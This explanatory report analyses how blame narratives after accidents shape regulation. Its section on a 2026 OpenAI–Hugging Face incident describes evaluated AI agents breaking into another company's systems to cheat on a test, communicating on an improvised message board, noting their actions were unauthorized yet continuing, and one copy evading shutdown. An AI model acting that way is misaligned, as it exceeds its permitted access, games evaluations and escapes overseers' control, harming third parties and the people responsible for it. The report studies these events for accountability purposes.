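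A study of the Deepwater Horizon disaster supports this suspicion. The drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on April 20, 2010, killing 11 workers and starting an oil spill that lasted about three months. For *Framing a Disaster in Multiple Media*, Merry collected 1,394 blog posts, emails, press releases and testimonies about the disaster from 33 American environmental groups. Coders recorded whom the groups blamed in each document, what they blamed them for, and which policies they mentioned.

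The groups began assigning blame within days, long before anyone had established why the well failed. On April 24 the League of Conservation Voters blamed Americans' addiction to oil. The groups used that story in more than 20% of their communications in the first ten days. They could tell it without knowing the details of the accident, and it supported the climate legislation that many of them were already seeking. BP, which operated the rig, was the least mentioned of the four main targets in those ten days. Over the whole period, the groups blamed someone for causing the spill in only 13.6% of their communications. They blamed someone for the response to it in 27.4%, and for other harms, such as politicians' acceptance of oil money, in 33.3%.

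Merry calls this practice "blame-casting". It makes the timing test almost useless for organized groups, because their stories are ready before the accident. But the groups did respond to evidence. Their criticism of the federal government grew as investigators exposed corruption at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling. By early August, this criticism appeared in more than 30% of communications.

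The Obama administration suspended plans for exploratory drilling in the Arctic and off Virginia, and the Interior Department tightened safety requirements. The executive branch could take these measures without Congress, which did not raise the limit on oil companies' liability for spills or pass climate legislation, the main remedy in the "addiction" story that led the early response. Merry infers that the groups had some influence because the government adopted several of their goals, but acknowledges that the link is hard to demonstrate. The inference is weak, since a government facing the largest oil spill in its history had reason to tighten drilling safety without any campaign.

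### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon argued that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop largely separately, in three "streams" (summarized in Warnement, 2015, *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*). In his theory, a window for change opens when at least two streams come together, and success is more likely when all three do. The window soon closes, so an advocate who already has a finished proposal has an advantage.

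A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. Thomas Birkland, who has done much of the research on such "focusing events", defines a potential focusing event as sudden, fairly rare and harmful, with its harm concentrated in a place or community, and known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The MAX crashes fit this definition easily. The Autopilot deaths fit it poorly as a group because they happened one at a time over several years. The Cruise dragging incident doesn't meet the last condition because some officials knew about it days before the public did.

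Birkland's *After Disaster* compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He originally assumed that a focusing event clarifies its causes and so helps people learn from it. In a 2019 conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, he calls that view incomplete at best. He argues that events can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but don't guarantee change, and that a large event often widens the argument instead of settling it.

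His example is the attacks of September 11, 2001. The hijackers had carried weapons past airport checkpoints and broken into unlocked cockpits, but legislators took up a wide range of aviation security measures beyond screening and cockpit doors. Most of these measures were already familiar to specialists. Conservatives had wanted much of the Patriot Act, the main change to criminal law, for years. Congress passed the act long before the official commission on the attacks reported in 2004, so the commission's findings could not have shaped it.

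Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose research Birkland cites, found that the American nuclear industry's political support had collapsed by 1974, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Many people still believe the accident ended the industry's growth. Anyone who looked only at what happened after the accident would overstate its effect.

Kingdon's theory fits the MAX well. The crashes provided the problem, and the investigations provided many of the solutions. Politics also changed, for reasons unrelated to either crash. Democrats took control of the House in January 2019, between the two accidents, and so gained control of the committee that ran the longest inquiry. The Tempe crash happened while the Senate was considering a bill that would have loosened the rules. That bill was the proposal closest to adoption, but it ran counter to the remedy that the negligence story implied,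 and opponents used the crash to help stop it.

Birkland and Warnement argue that ideas from one event can reappear after a later one, so Warnement proposes studying a series of disasters over decades. Judging each accident separately can miss these delayed effects. After Tempe, the NTSB recommended that experts review testing plans. Arizona ignored the recommendation, but California adopted something similar in 2026, after Cruise. The Tempe investigation may therefore have influenced a rule in another state eight years later, but nobody has traced this influence, and California could have taken the idea from elsewhere.

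Policy windows may also be getting narrower. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* compares Google searches for 18 hurricanes, six each from before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic. Public interest was significantly lower for the hurricanes during and after the pandemic. Suggested causes include misinformation and political polarization. However, six storms per period is a small sample, and search traffic does not measure support for new rules.

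### Rival explanations

Apart from the blame stories, the most obvious explanation for the Act is that the two MAX crashes killed 346 people. Kingdon thought the concentration of deaths also mattered, since one airliner crash gets more attention than many scattered car crashes that kill more people. Two disasters close together also have more effect than either would alone. But the death toll doesn't explain the other cases. Cruise lost its permits because of an accident in which nobody died, while NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Autopilot and obtained a software update.

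Studies of natural disasters also count against the idea that more deaths simply lead to more policy change. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. Countries that suffered more or worse disasters than usual in 2007–2011 did not then improve their ratings more than other countries did. This held whether the researchers counted events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Australia's disaster deaths were almost three times its long-term average and Canada's were less than half of its own, yet both countries' ratings barely changed.

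Self-ratings are a crude measure, and an average across 22 activities could hide one important new law. *Under which conditions do extreme events support a paradigm shift?* (Glaus, Gavilano and Ingold, 2024) avoids some of these problems by examining Swiss flood regulations themselves, from 1848 to 2020. It found that policy changed fundamentally only when a flood was large and influential groups already favored change. Attention from the media and parliament mattered less, which is some evidence against the theory that blame stories work by attracting attention. Floods have no manufacturer to blame, though, so blame may matter more after a machine fails.

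Regulators' legal powers explain the speed of the first sanctions better than any story does. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits immediately, whereas NHTSA had to build a case that Autopilot was defective. If NHTSA had licensed driver-assistance systems, the same story about inattentive drivers might have led to a restriction years earlier.

The rules may have grown out of proposals and concerns that existed before the accidents. Pennsylvania's task force and Arizona's preference for light regulation both predated the Tempe crash, and complaints about blocked streets predated the Cruise dragging. This explanation is weaker for the MAX, because the 2020 Act reversed Congress's own recent policy on delegation. Critics of delegation may well have had proposals ready, but something had to change legislators' minds.

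Industry influence explains the details of the rules better than their existence. Boeing, the strongest of the four companies, could not stop the Act, but Congress kept delegated certification and later exempted two MAX models from the new cockpit requirement. In California, developers persuaded the DMV to replace one of its reporting rules. Companies did not always get their own bills passed either. The developers' federal bill to loosen vehicle standards failed, and Florida's proposal to limit liability died in committee.

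China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did. This put more pressure on the FAA than any story told in Washington could have, because airlines could not fly the aircraft in much of the world's airspace, whatever the FAA believed. That pressure explains the American grounding, but it explains the Act less well, since Congress passed it 21 months later. The three road cases involved no equivalent pressure, because no foreign authority could stop a test car in Arizona or a robotaxi in San Francisco.

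Relatives of the MAX victims organized, testified to Congress, and pursued the fraud case for years. Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber, and the woman dragged by the Cruise car settled with Cruise. People who settle can sometimes still campaign, but a settlement removes a lawsuit that would have kept the accident in the news. Even the MAX families had limited influence, since the government changed the law but didn't give them the criminal trial they wanted.

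These explanations overlap. Foreign groundings made the negligence story about Boeing more believable, and the families helped keep it in public view. A story may have mattered most as the way other pressures affected the text of a law. If so, it makes little sense to ask whether the story or the pressure was responsible.

### When the power comes before the story

An agency may also choose its story to fit the action it can take, so that the rule or sanction shapes the story rather than the reverse. California's regulations let the DMV suspend a permit if vehicles are unsafe or a company misrepresents safety information, and its order against Cruise gave those two reasons. NHTSA had a crash-reporting order, so it described Cruise's conduct as a reporting failure. Prosecutors in the Boeing case needed to identify people who had deceived someone, so they said two employees had deceived the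 FAA. None of these accounts was false, but each agency left out whatever it had no power to remedy.

Birkland reports a related pattern in research with Regina Lawrence on American school shootings. After the 1999 attack at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents, communities and a lack of funding for prevention programs. Members of Congress gave much the same explanations as the media. But the laws they passed mainly set harsher penalties and funded school security and violence prevention. Congress could not easily restrict entertainment and does not run the schools, so its laws addressed only some of the causes its members had named.

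The broadest accounts of the four accidents came from bodies that could not carry out a remedy themselves. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, criticized Uber, Arizona, NHTSA and the vehicle's operator over a single death. The House committee's staff blamed both Boeing and the FAA. An investigator that doesn't have to justify a sanction has less reason to limit its account to a few parties, and may even have a reason to include more, since recommendations are its main product.

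One way to detect this reversal is to check who told the story first. A city supervisor described the Cruise dragging to *Forbes* more than two weeks before the DMV issued its suspension order, so the department did not invent the story to justify it. The fraud account of the MAX is harder to judge. The committee had accused Boeing of concealment before prosecutors filed their charge, but its accusation was much broader. Prosecutors appear to have narrowed an existing story to what they could charge.

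Officials also have their own reputations to protect. Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argues that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. He lists strategies such as keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, passing the decision to someone else and joining a position that has become popular. Several of the responses fit his theory. The FAA grounded the MAX after other regulators had made it risky to be the last to act, and Congress left the FAA to write most of the rules the Act required. But no response could count against the theory if officials who act are avoiding blame for the last accident and officials who refuse are avoiding blame for the cost of a rule.

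### National differences and the Xiaomi crash

All four cases came before American authorities, which may have made their outcomes more alike. In *Restoring reason*, Jasanoff (2005) compared how three countries explained their own disasters. After the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India never produced an account that all sides accepted. Union Carbide blamed a saboteur, while some critics blamed a global system that let multinational companies endanger the poor. A $470 million settlement in 1989 ended the main legal case, but the dispute continued, and victims were still campaigning twenty years after the leak.

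In Britain, a judge-led inquiry into the government's handling of BSE, the cattle disease that spread to people, found serious errors but told readers who wanted "villains or scapegoats" that they would be disappointed. The government abolished the agriculture ministry. The American commission on the September 11 attacks also avoided blaming individuals. It blamed agencies' failure to share and analyze information, and recommended a single director of intelligence. Jasanoff attributes these differences to each country's habits in deciding what counts as reliable public knowledge.

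The comparison is limited because a factory leak, a slow epidemic and a deliberate attack would probably produce different responses even within one country. Still, the British case is an exception to Stone's view that structural stories have little political use. Britain abolished a ministry without having to blame anyone, although critics had attacked the ministry for years and a new party had come to power. The penalties for Cruise's reports and the Act's disclosure rules also fit the American preference for treating failures as problems of information.

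China responded much faster than the United States to a similar problem with driver assistance. On March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 using driver assistance hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi published data showing that the car had warned of an obstacle and that the driver had taken over only seconds before the impact. The data fit both an operator-error story, in which the driver reacted late, and a negligence story, in which carmakers had promoted "smart driving" and then left drivers seconds to respond.

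On April 16, 18 days after the crash, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology called in carmakers. It told them to stop exaggerated advertising, explain the limits of their systems and stop using software updates to try out features on customers' cars without approval. California's case against Tesla's product names took more than three years to change the company's marketing.

The advertising limits pass the tests of timing and fit, since they followed the negligence story and addressed the cause given in it. The limits on updates fit less well, because nothing in Xiaomi's account suggested a faulty update. They came from a notice that the ministry and China's market regulator issued on February 28, a month before the crash, to tighten control of vehicle approvals, recalls and software updates. The April meeting was part of carrying out that notice. The crash probably made the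 work more urgent and the advertising limits more prominent.

The ministry's legal power helps explain the speed of the response. It approves car models before companies can sell them, so carmakers had good reason to comply with an instruction given at a meeting. NHTSA does not approve models before sale. Three deaths in China brought a quicker response than a longer series of deaths in Teslas, which again suggests that the number of victims matters less than what the regulator can do.

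### What four cases cannot prove

Four cases are too few to measure how much a blame story usually matters, because there are more plausible causes than cases and several of those causes changed at the same time. The cases can still disprove general claims. The Cruise accident shows that a severe sanction does not require a death, and the months between the MAX crashes show that a published negligence story is not always enough to make a regulator act.

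The choice of cases adds to the problem, because all four became famous partly through the official action that followed. An accident with an equally damning story but no consequences would be less likely to attract a long investigation, and so less likely to appear in any comparison. Birkland acknowledges a similar difficulty with focusing events, since researchers can tell how much an event focused attention only from its later effects. Anyone who classifies a blame story already knowing which rule followed may also choose the version that matches the rule.

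The cases are also not independent. The same NHTSA reporting order covered Tesla and Cruise, and the NTSB investigated Autopilot crashes and the Tempe crash during the same years. Officials who had learned from one accident already had that knowledge when they dealt with the next.

A better study would select accidents before their regulatory outcome was known, drawing on the large set of crash reports NHTSA has collected since 2021. Researchers could match crashes with similar injuries and technology, record the first public explanation of each, and see which ones led to a defect investigation. They would still have to separate the effect of the explanation from that of the evidence behind it, perhaps by comparing crashes in which police blamed the driver before and after the vehicle's data became available. New federal laws are too rare for this method, so research on the MAX Act would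 still depend on the records and testimony of the people who wrote it.

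## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI models taking a cybersecurity test set by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No employee had told them to do this; they were looking for material that would help them pass the test. The immediate harm was small. According to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), the models reached some internal datasets and service credentials, and Hugging Face then revoked the stolen credentials and repaired the weaknesses.

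Anyone comparing the blame stories in the four earlier cases already knows which rules followed. In this case, the main inquiries and bills were still unfinished in the fall of 2026, so we can record who told which story before anyone could fit it to the outcome. There is also no obvious operator to blame, because no one was watching the agents the way Rafaela Vasquez was supposed to watch the road.

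### Warnings, decisions and disclosures

Much of the dispute is about when OpenAI's staff knew that something was wrong. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and from *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, for which Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) assembled a chronology from the company's disclosures.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
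|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | Lets the work continue |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and researchers trace the activity to agents under evaluation | Staff advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | Another alert reveals that agents have compromised an internal system | Opens a security incident and makes partial repairs |
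| July 7 | | Resumes the evaluations |
| July 10–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the breach without knowing who was behind it | |
| July 19 | A further alert | Begins stopping evaluation runs, by its own account |
| July 20–21 | | Connects its models to the breach, then tells Hugging Face and the public |
| July 23–29 | | Shuts down the research models, stops their training and use, and finds a last copy still running |
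| August 26 | Outside investigators publish a report | Publishes its own technical report |

Nguyen and colleagues count 64 days from the first observation to the discovery of that last copy, the latest possible end point. The count falls to 54 days if it ends when OpenAI says it began halting runs. The shorter figure barely helps the company, since about 45 days had already passed when the intrusion into Hugging Face began.

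OpenAI's better answer is that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages were not apparent to the leaders who handled the July 5 alert. That may be true, but according to Nguyen and colleagues' chronology, OpenAI researchers had identified the board eight days earlier. The people deciding whether to restart lacked information that others in the company had. Something similar happened at Boeing, where the chief engineer approved the MCAS redesign without knowing that it relied on one sensor. OpenAI has accepted part of this criticism, acknowledging that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident and that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

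OpenAI was slow to notice the breach but fairly quick to admit its part once it had made the connection. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its models were responsible, according to a Reuters report cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that state laws on AI incidents did not require OpenAI to disclose anything, because the harm fell far below their thresholds. OpenAI was slower to release details. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions, and the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On July 28, after Reuters had reported that the agents had also compromised an account at a second company, OpenAI disclosed breaches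 of several other services.

Regulators fined Cruise only for what it left out of its reports. OpenAI has given them fewer such omissions to act on, although the late disclosure of the other breaches may interest them.

### A rogue machine, a warning shot or bad management

The first story to spread was that a machine had gone rogue. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) described the AI as carrying out "a multistep plot of its own creation". Senators later used the same language, and Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their concern about attacks by "rogue AI agents". This is a form of the intent story in which the machine itself has the intent. It fits imperfectly, because the agents were trying to get test answers and the evidence doesn't suggest they wanted to damage Hugging Face. But some of them wrote, in reasoning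 that OpenAI later published, that their actions were arguably unauthorized, and then continued.

OpenAI prefers to call the incident a "warning shot". The company described it as a warning "for us and for the world" and added that many other developers' models would soon have comparable abilities. Safety researchers have used the phrase too. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. This account makes the remedy a field-wide effort to control increasingly capable systems, and it spreads the blame across the field as well. Jackson and Ford (2026) spread it furthest, arguing in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the government, Congress, the public, safety researchers and the companies were all unprepared.

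Blaming a general lack of preparation is convenient for OpenAI, because it makes the company merely the first to have such an incident. However, OpenAI also said that the incident "should never have occurred", and it accepted delays to its own work in response. It paused some of its training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), and in late August its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold.

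A third group blames the incident on ordinary bad management. Nguyen, Meyer, Pickersgill and Kshirsagar argue this in their article and in a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards, for which companies can be held to account. Their main evidence is the warnings of May and June, along with OpenAI's acknowledgment that it had loosened its rules for certain work. Muncaster (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes the security specialist Cris Thomas making the same case: "the AI didn't rent the servers, design the experiment, lower the guardrails". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Booth that test environments of this type are "notoriously insecure", which makes an escape seem less surprising.

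Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, blames journalists for accepting the industry's account of powerful agents. That criticism is fair for some of the July coverage, but reporters changed their emphasis when the evidence changed. On the day OpenAI published its technical report, Axios presented the incident as negligence under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

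### Would "rogue" language help OpenAI's defense?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that calling the agents rogue, autonomous or misaligned (pursuing goals their developer did not intend) risks helping OpenAI defend itself against negligence claims. Such claims usually fail if the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen the danger, and an unpredictable machine acting on its own sounds like something nobody could foresee. OpenAI has described the incident in similar terms. Its spokesperson called it "unprecedented" in July, and in August the company wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed".

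The argument is strongest in criminal law. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that hacking statutes may be hard to use because prosecutors often have to prove intent, a standard legislators wrote for human offenders. If the machine broke in on its own, no person at OpenAI intended it.

In a civil case, the company could hurt its defense as much as help it by claiming that its agents had a will of their own. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, a category they have applied to activities like blasting with explosives. Anyone who carries on such an activity must pay for the damage it causes, however careful they were. One reason for the category is that some danger remains even when everyone takes care, so the company would strengthen Porcaro's argument by making its AI appear more uncontrollable.

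OpenAI has also weakened any claim that it was surprised. Its August statement describes cheating by AI systems as a familiar problem and gives an example from a decade ago. An employee told Booth that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company. OpenAI has also called this breach a warning shot, so it will find it hard to describe the next one as unforeseeable.

The worry about investigations has better support than the worry about courts. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff spent a total of six days at the company with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers what its title describes. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. But as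 Nguyen and colleagues point out, the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, or the company's own investigation and planned remedies. Resodihardjo's general point about terms of reference applies here, because an inquiry into what the agents did will produce findings about agents. No outside body has yet published an equally detailed inquiry into what the managers did.

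Still, talk of rogue agents has not so far protected OpenAI from blame. The senators who spoke of them were also proposing to make developers liable. It would be a firmer test if OpenAI argued in a court filing that it should not be held responsible because its agents acted independently, and a judge responded to that argument.

### The models' behavior as a separate hazard

Nguyen and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a model's outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans". Others think this leaves out the most important fact about the incident. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* treats the breach as a textbook example of an AI trying to succeed at its task in ways its makers did not intend. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to face the implications. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research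 tests models for deception, asked what to expect of much more powerful models if developers could not contain this one.

OpenAI's later tests give the management story some support, because they show that the company had built useful safeguards for its customers but did not use them in its own experiments. When it ran the same kind of evaluation with the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

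These figures may be too favorable, because OpenAI produced them afterward and had tuned its monitoring tools for the review to detect the behavior it was looking for. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June staff had investigated one and let the run continue.

The best evidence for a separate hazard comes from outside OpenAI. Porcaro notes that the UK's AI Security Institute had just reported a model trying to break into the institute's own infrastructure during a test, and Anthropic has since disclosed unauthorized actions by its models. These organizations have different managers and procedures, so if their models behave in similar ways, better management at OpenAI would contain the tendency there without removing it.

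It seems to me a mistake to treat the two accounts as rivals, and the earlier cases suggest why.

The NTSB treated automation complacency as a real human tendency and still faulted Uber for failing to guard against it. A model's tendency to cheat can likewise be real, and a developer that knows about it has more reason to take precautions. The accounts do imply different remedies. Clear rules for stopping a run would be enough if management was the whole problem, but if the models' behavior is also a problem, developers have to change how they train them, and someone has to test models that the public never uses, such as the main one in this incident.

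### The three dismissed researchers

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, identifies them as Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had worked on the company's investigation of the breach, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager. Korbak was also METR's technical contact.

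OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On October 9, the day after they published a letter about their dismissals, the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR or the breach.

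The researchers' accounts differ from the company's and, in part, from each other's. Korbak said he was told verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which he described as his job. Wang said the company's reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. All three deny leaking to a news site concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model, and they fear the company will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

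The dismissals, which Nguyen and colleagues call "telling", are weak evidence about the breach itself because they came more than two months later and neither side has published enough to establish the reasons for them. They could matter more to the inquiries still under way. Whistleblowers told the House committee a good deal about Boeing, and OpenAI employees who saw three colleagues leave abruptly may hesitate to talk to investigators, even if the company had good grounds for the dismissals.

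### Senators and the liability bill

Each story points toward a different response, although the people proposing the responses often mix the stories:

| Story | What it implies | Closest response so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue machine | Someone must answer for what agents do | Senate bill on civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents |
| Warning shot | Developers and government must test and control powerful models | White House accord; separate Senate bill on federal testing |
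| Bad management | Officials must examine the company's decisions | Federal Trade Commission and state inquiries |

At the Senate hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30, the chairman, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, made a product liability argument. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes him as saying, "At the end of the day, they're a product." He said whoever makes a product recklessly should answer for the damage. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend, and the company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday.

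The day before, Hawley had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to companies and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced the bill by the evening of October 1.

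OpenAI was both developer and user in the Hugging Face case, so the division between the two would not have mattered. The word "reckless" would have been very important, because it normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than carelessness. The warnings of May and June would be a plaintiff's best evidence, but OpenAI could reply that the leaders who restarted the evaluations did not understand what the agents had been doing. Such a standard can favor a company whose staff fail to pass bad news upward, unless courts count what junior employees knew as the company's knowledge.

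Ohm urged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers, which would avoid the question of who knew. On October 7, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hugging Face is such a third party, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defenses and to publish the details of the hack (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*).

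Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley is also pressing for a vote on a separate bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal. The bill would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for the risk of incidents, including loss of control. Such testing is the remedy that follows most directly from the warning-shot story, but most of Hawley's fellow Republicans at the hearing were more worried about falling behind China.

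### The White House accord

The Trump administration has preferred existing law and voluntary promises to new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that liability under current law would work better than regulation. Legal experts told Eastland that current law may not be strong enough, and few precedents settle how careful a developer must be or how to divide responsibility between developer and user. If those experts are right, relying on existing law leaves these questions to the first judge who hears a suitable case.

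On September 29, the day before the hearing, AI executives at the White House signed an accord that President Trump called "morally binding". It made each company responsible for developing its technology safely and described layers of controls and audits. Senator Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough.

Audits fit the story that blames management, since a good auditor might have asked who at OpenAI could stop a run and whether the warnings reached that person. But if AI companies chose and paid their own auditors, those auditors would have a conflict of interest like that of the Boeing employees who checked the company's designs for the FAA. Uber's case is another reason for caution, since few self-driving car developers had submitted voluntary safety reports to NHTSA.

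### The federal and state inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026. On October 14 it sent both companies civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The commission asked for marketing materials, privacy policies, and documents on security incidents and safeguards. It plans to make senior executives testify. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

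The FTC's choice of documents reflects its powers. It can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, but the breach hit another company, and OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The FTC may therefore have to argue that OpenAI misled customers about how safe its products or practices were. That would turn a story about a badly run experiment into one about deceptive marketing, which was also the issue in the California DMV's case against Tesla over the name "Autopilot".

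State attorneys general have also opened inquiries. By early November, Nguyen and colleagues had listed a coalition of them along with individual attorneys general in California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, and complained that much of the public discussion of these inquiries had shifted to talk of rogue agents. In a separate matter, a group of attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, accusing it of misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

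## Chatbot deaths, the Minab strike and blame on users

Two other disputes over AI, unlike the Hugging Face breach, involve a user who could take the blame, as drivers have. In lawsuits over suicides after long chatbot conversations, the user is also the victim. In the dispute over an American missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, the users are military staff whom the Pentagon has not named.

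### Two teenagers and two defenses

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its two founders and Google. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she argued that the app was defectively designed, partly because it imitated a person and did too little to protect children.

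The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) analyzes a bill that followed and includes part of Setzer's conversations with the chatbot. The chatbot told him not to talk that way when he wrote openly about suicide, but encouraged him when he wrote indirectly on his last night. A warning delivered in character, by the persona he had become attached to, is a poor substitute for ending the conversation and directing him to help, though the company could cite the first reply as a working safeguard.

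Character Technologies mainly raised a free-speech defense rather than blaming Setzer. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, and she allowed the product-liability claims to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in the conversations. That distinction is hard to draw for a chatbot, because designing one largely means shaping what it says.

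No jury considered the distinction. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* describes a court filing of January 7, 2026, which shows that Garcia had settled with all the defendants, who also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Conway's ruling therefore remains an early view from one trial judge that other courts do not have to follow.

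OpenAI blamed the user much more directly in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had confided in ChatGPT for months. In its answer that November, OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to Adam's misuse and unforeseeable use of the product. It said he had broken terms that required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

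Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts raise a serious question about causation, since his parents have to show that the chatbot made a difference and not just that he used it. The 100 referrals are less helpful to OpenAI because, like the 23 Autopilot lockouts before the Key Largo crash, they suggest that the software kept detecting a danger and kept operating. According to the parents' complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm.

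The weakest part of OpenAI's defense is the word "unforeseeable," because this misuse looks foreseeable. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Two months later it estimated that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Although the company could not have predicted Adam Raine's death in particular, it could certainly expect some of its users to be suicidal.

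Blaming the user also has a harsher legal effect here than in Key Largo, where the plaintiffs were bystanders who were not at fault. A family suing over a suicide does so on behalf of the user. In California, the damages are reduced if a jury finds that the user was partly at fault. Under a 2023 Florida law, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault for their own harm generally recovers nothing, although a jury would have to judge a 14-year-old by what can be expected of a child.

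### What the companies changed

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. That November, Character.AI went further and stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies were facing lawsuits, hearings and new legislation at the same time, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one of these pressures.

Litigation continued after these changes. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, and accused the company of negligence.

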